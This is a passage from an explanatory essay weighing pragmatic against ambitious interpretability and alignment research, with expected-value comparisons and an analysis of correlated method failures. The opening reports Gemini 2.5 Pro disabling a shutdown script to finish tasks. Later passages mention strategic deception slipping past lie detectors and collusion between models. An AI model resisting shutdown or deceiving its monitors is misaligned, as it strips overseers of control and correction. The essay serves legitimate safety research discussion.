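Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script to finish some math problems, researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that the shutdown instruction did, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues have given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, but they don't want all ambitious work to stop, and they agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They claim that one more researcher would usually do more good on practical problems, especially if dangerous AI could arrive within two to five years.

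A proxy task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. They also describe an Anthropic project that started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a testable pattern in the model's activity, and the project might have gone nowhere if they had needed a test from the start.

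### Replies from defenders of ambitious work

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works now. He compares using partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. He thinks many pragmatic approaches will definitely fail at some point and that their users are only hoping they last long enough.

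Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers' explanation of one simple behaviour of a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress, although the team trained new models to be easy to understand instead of explaining existing ones. Gao adds that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement but also shows how far away the goal is.

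A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is possible, because no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. ARC avoids this objection because its explanations are for programs to use.

Richard Ngo objects to the pragmatic approach because he thinks the most important breakthroughs rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful. He thinks Newton and Darwin couldn't have given one, and he worries that young researchers will give up on deep understanding before they know what they are giving up. Shah replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many researchers expect such improvements to reduce the risk substantially. History supports both views to some extent, but Newton and Darwin had no deadline, so Ngo's argument is weaker if researchers have only a few years.

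*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers train an AI assistant to interpret another model. The assistant might have to predict the model's behaviour from its internal activity, passing everything it learns through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. People get answers they can often check, and training pushes the assistant to understand the whole model. But it would presumably understand the model completely only with unlimited data. With less, it might do well on ordinary behaviour and miss a model that acts differently when it matters, much like the reporter in ELK.

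### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a team has three years and can choose between a whole plan and a practical project. The practical project has a 60% chance of producing something worth 10 units of safety, so its expected value is 6. The plan has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 100 units if it worked. If it fails, there is a 20% chance that it leaves behind a technique worth 5 units, so a failure is worth 1 unit on average. The plan's expected value is therefore 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, so the team should choose it.

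| Chance that the plan works | Value of the plan | If a failure is worth 5 on average | If success is worth only 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |

With the original numbers, the plan beats the practical project if its chance of success is above about 5%. ARC's reported 10–20% is well above that threshold, and Matolcsi's estimate is below it, so people who agree about every other number can reach opposite conclusions. By-products change the answer only if they are nearly as valuable as the practical project's results. A plan with a 1% chance of success roughly breaks even only if a failure is worth 5 units. Halving the value of success raises the break-even chance to about 10%.

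Finding out early also helps. If half the failures become clear after one year, the team can spend the remaining two years in those cases on practical work worth 4 units. The average value of a failure then rises from 1 unit to 3, and the break-even chance falls from 5% to about 3%. Christiano's 6 to 12 months is therefore an important part of his case, provided ARC really would stop.

This comparison applies to a single team. As more people join practical projects, each additional project is likely to add less, which favours having a few people work on a backup. Christiano wants only a little of the field's effort to go into fundamentally new methods, so he and Nanda's team disagree more about where the next researcher should go than about how the whole field should divide its effort.

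### Separate methods can fail together

The value of a backup also depends on whether it would still work when other methods fail, and a separable component can share a weakness with the components used alongside it. Dung and Mai found shared weaknesses among the cheapest techniques they compared. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers can all fail under the same five of the seven conditions they examined. All three rely on similar training and work best when judging an answer is easier than producing one.

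Iterated amplification looks much better in the same comparison. Dung and Mai's table shows it exposed to only two conditions, high cost and dangerous generalisation, but they write that it may also be open to deception and to collusion between models. They also treat the difficulty of judging answers as irrelevant to amplification, although Christiano's version needed an overseer who could judge them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for reviving amplification, but Dung and Mai are still right that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques.

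Suppose two methods each have a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if half of each method's failures come from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, both fail about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third method that relies on the same assumption, also 90% reliable, lowers the chance that everything fails only to 5.0%. Adding an independent plan with just a 10% chance of working instead lowers it to 4.7%, about twice the improvement.

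Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training produced models that merely pursue reward, in which case many of the alternatives would fail. But ARC needs a way to recognise a catastrophe. If it has to rely on human judgement for that, and the other methods have failed because people can no longer judge what AI systems do, ARC's plan would fail too.
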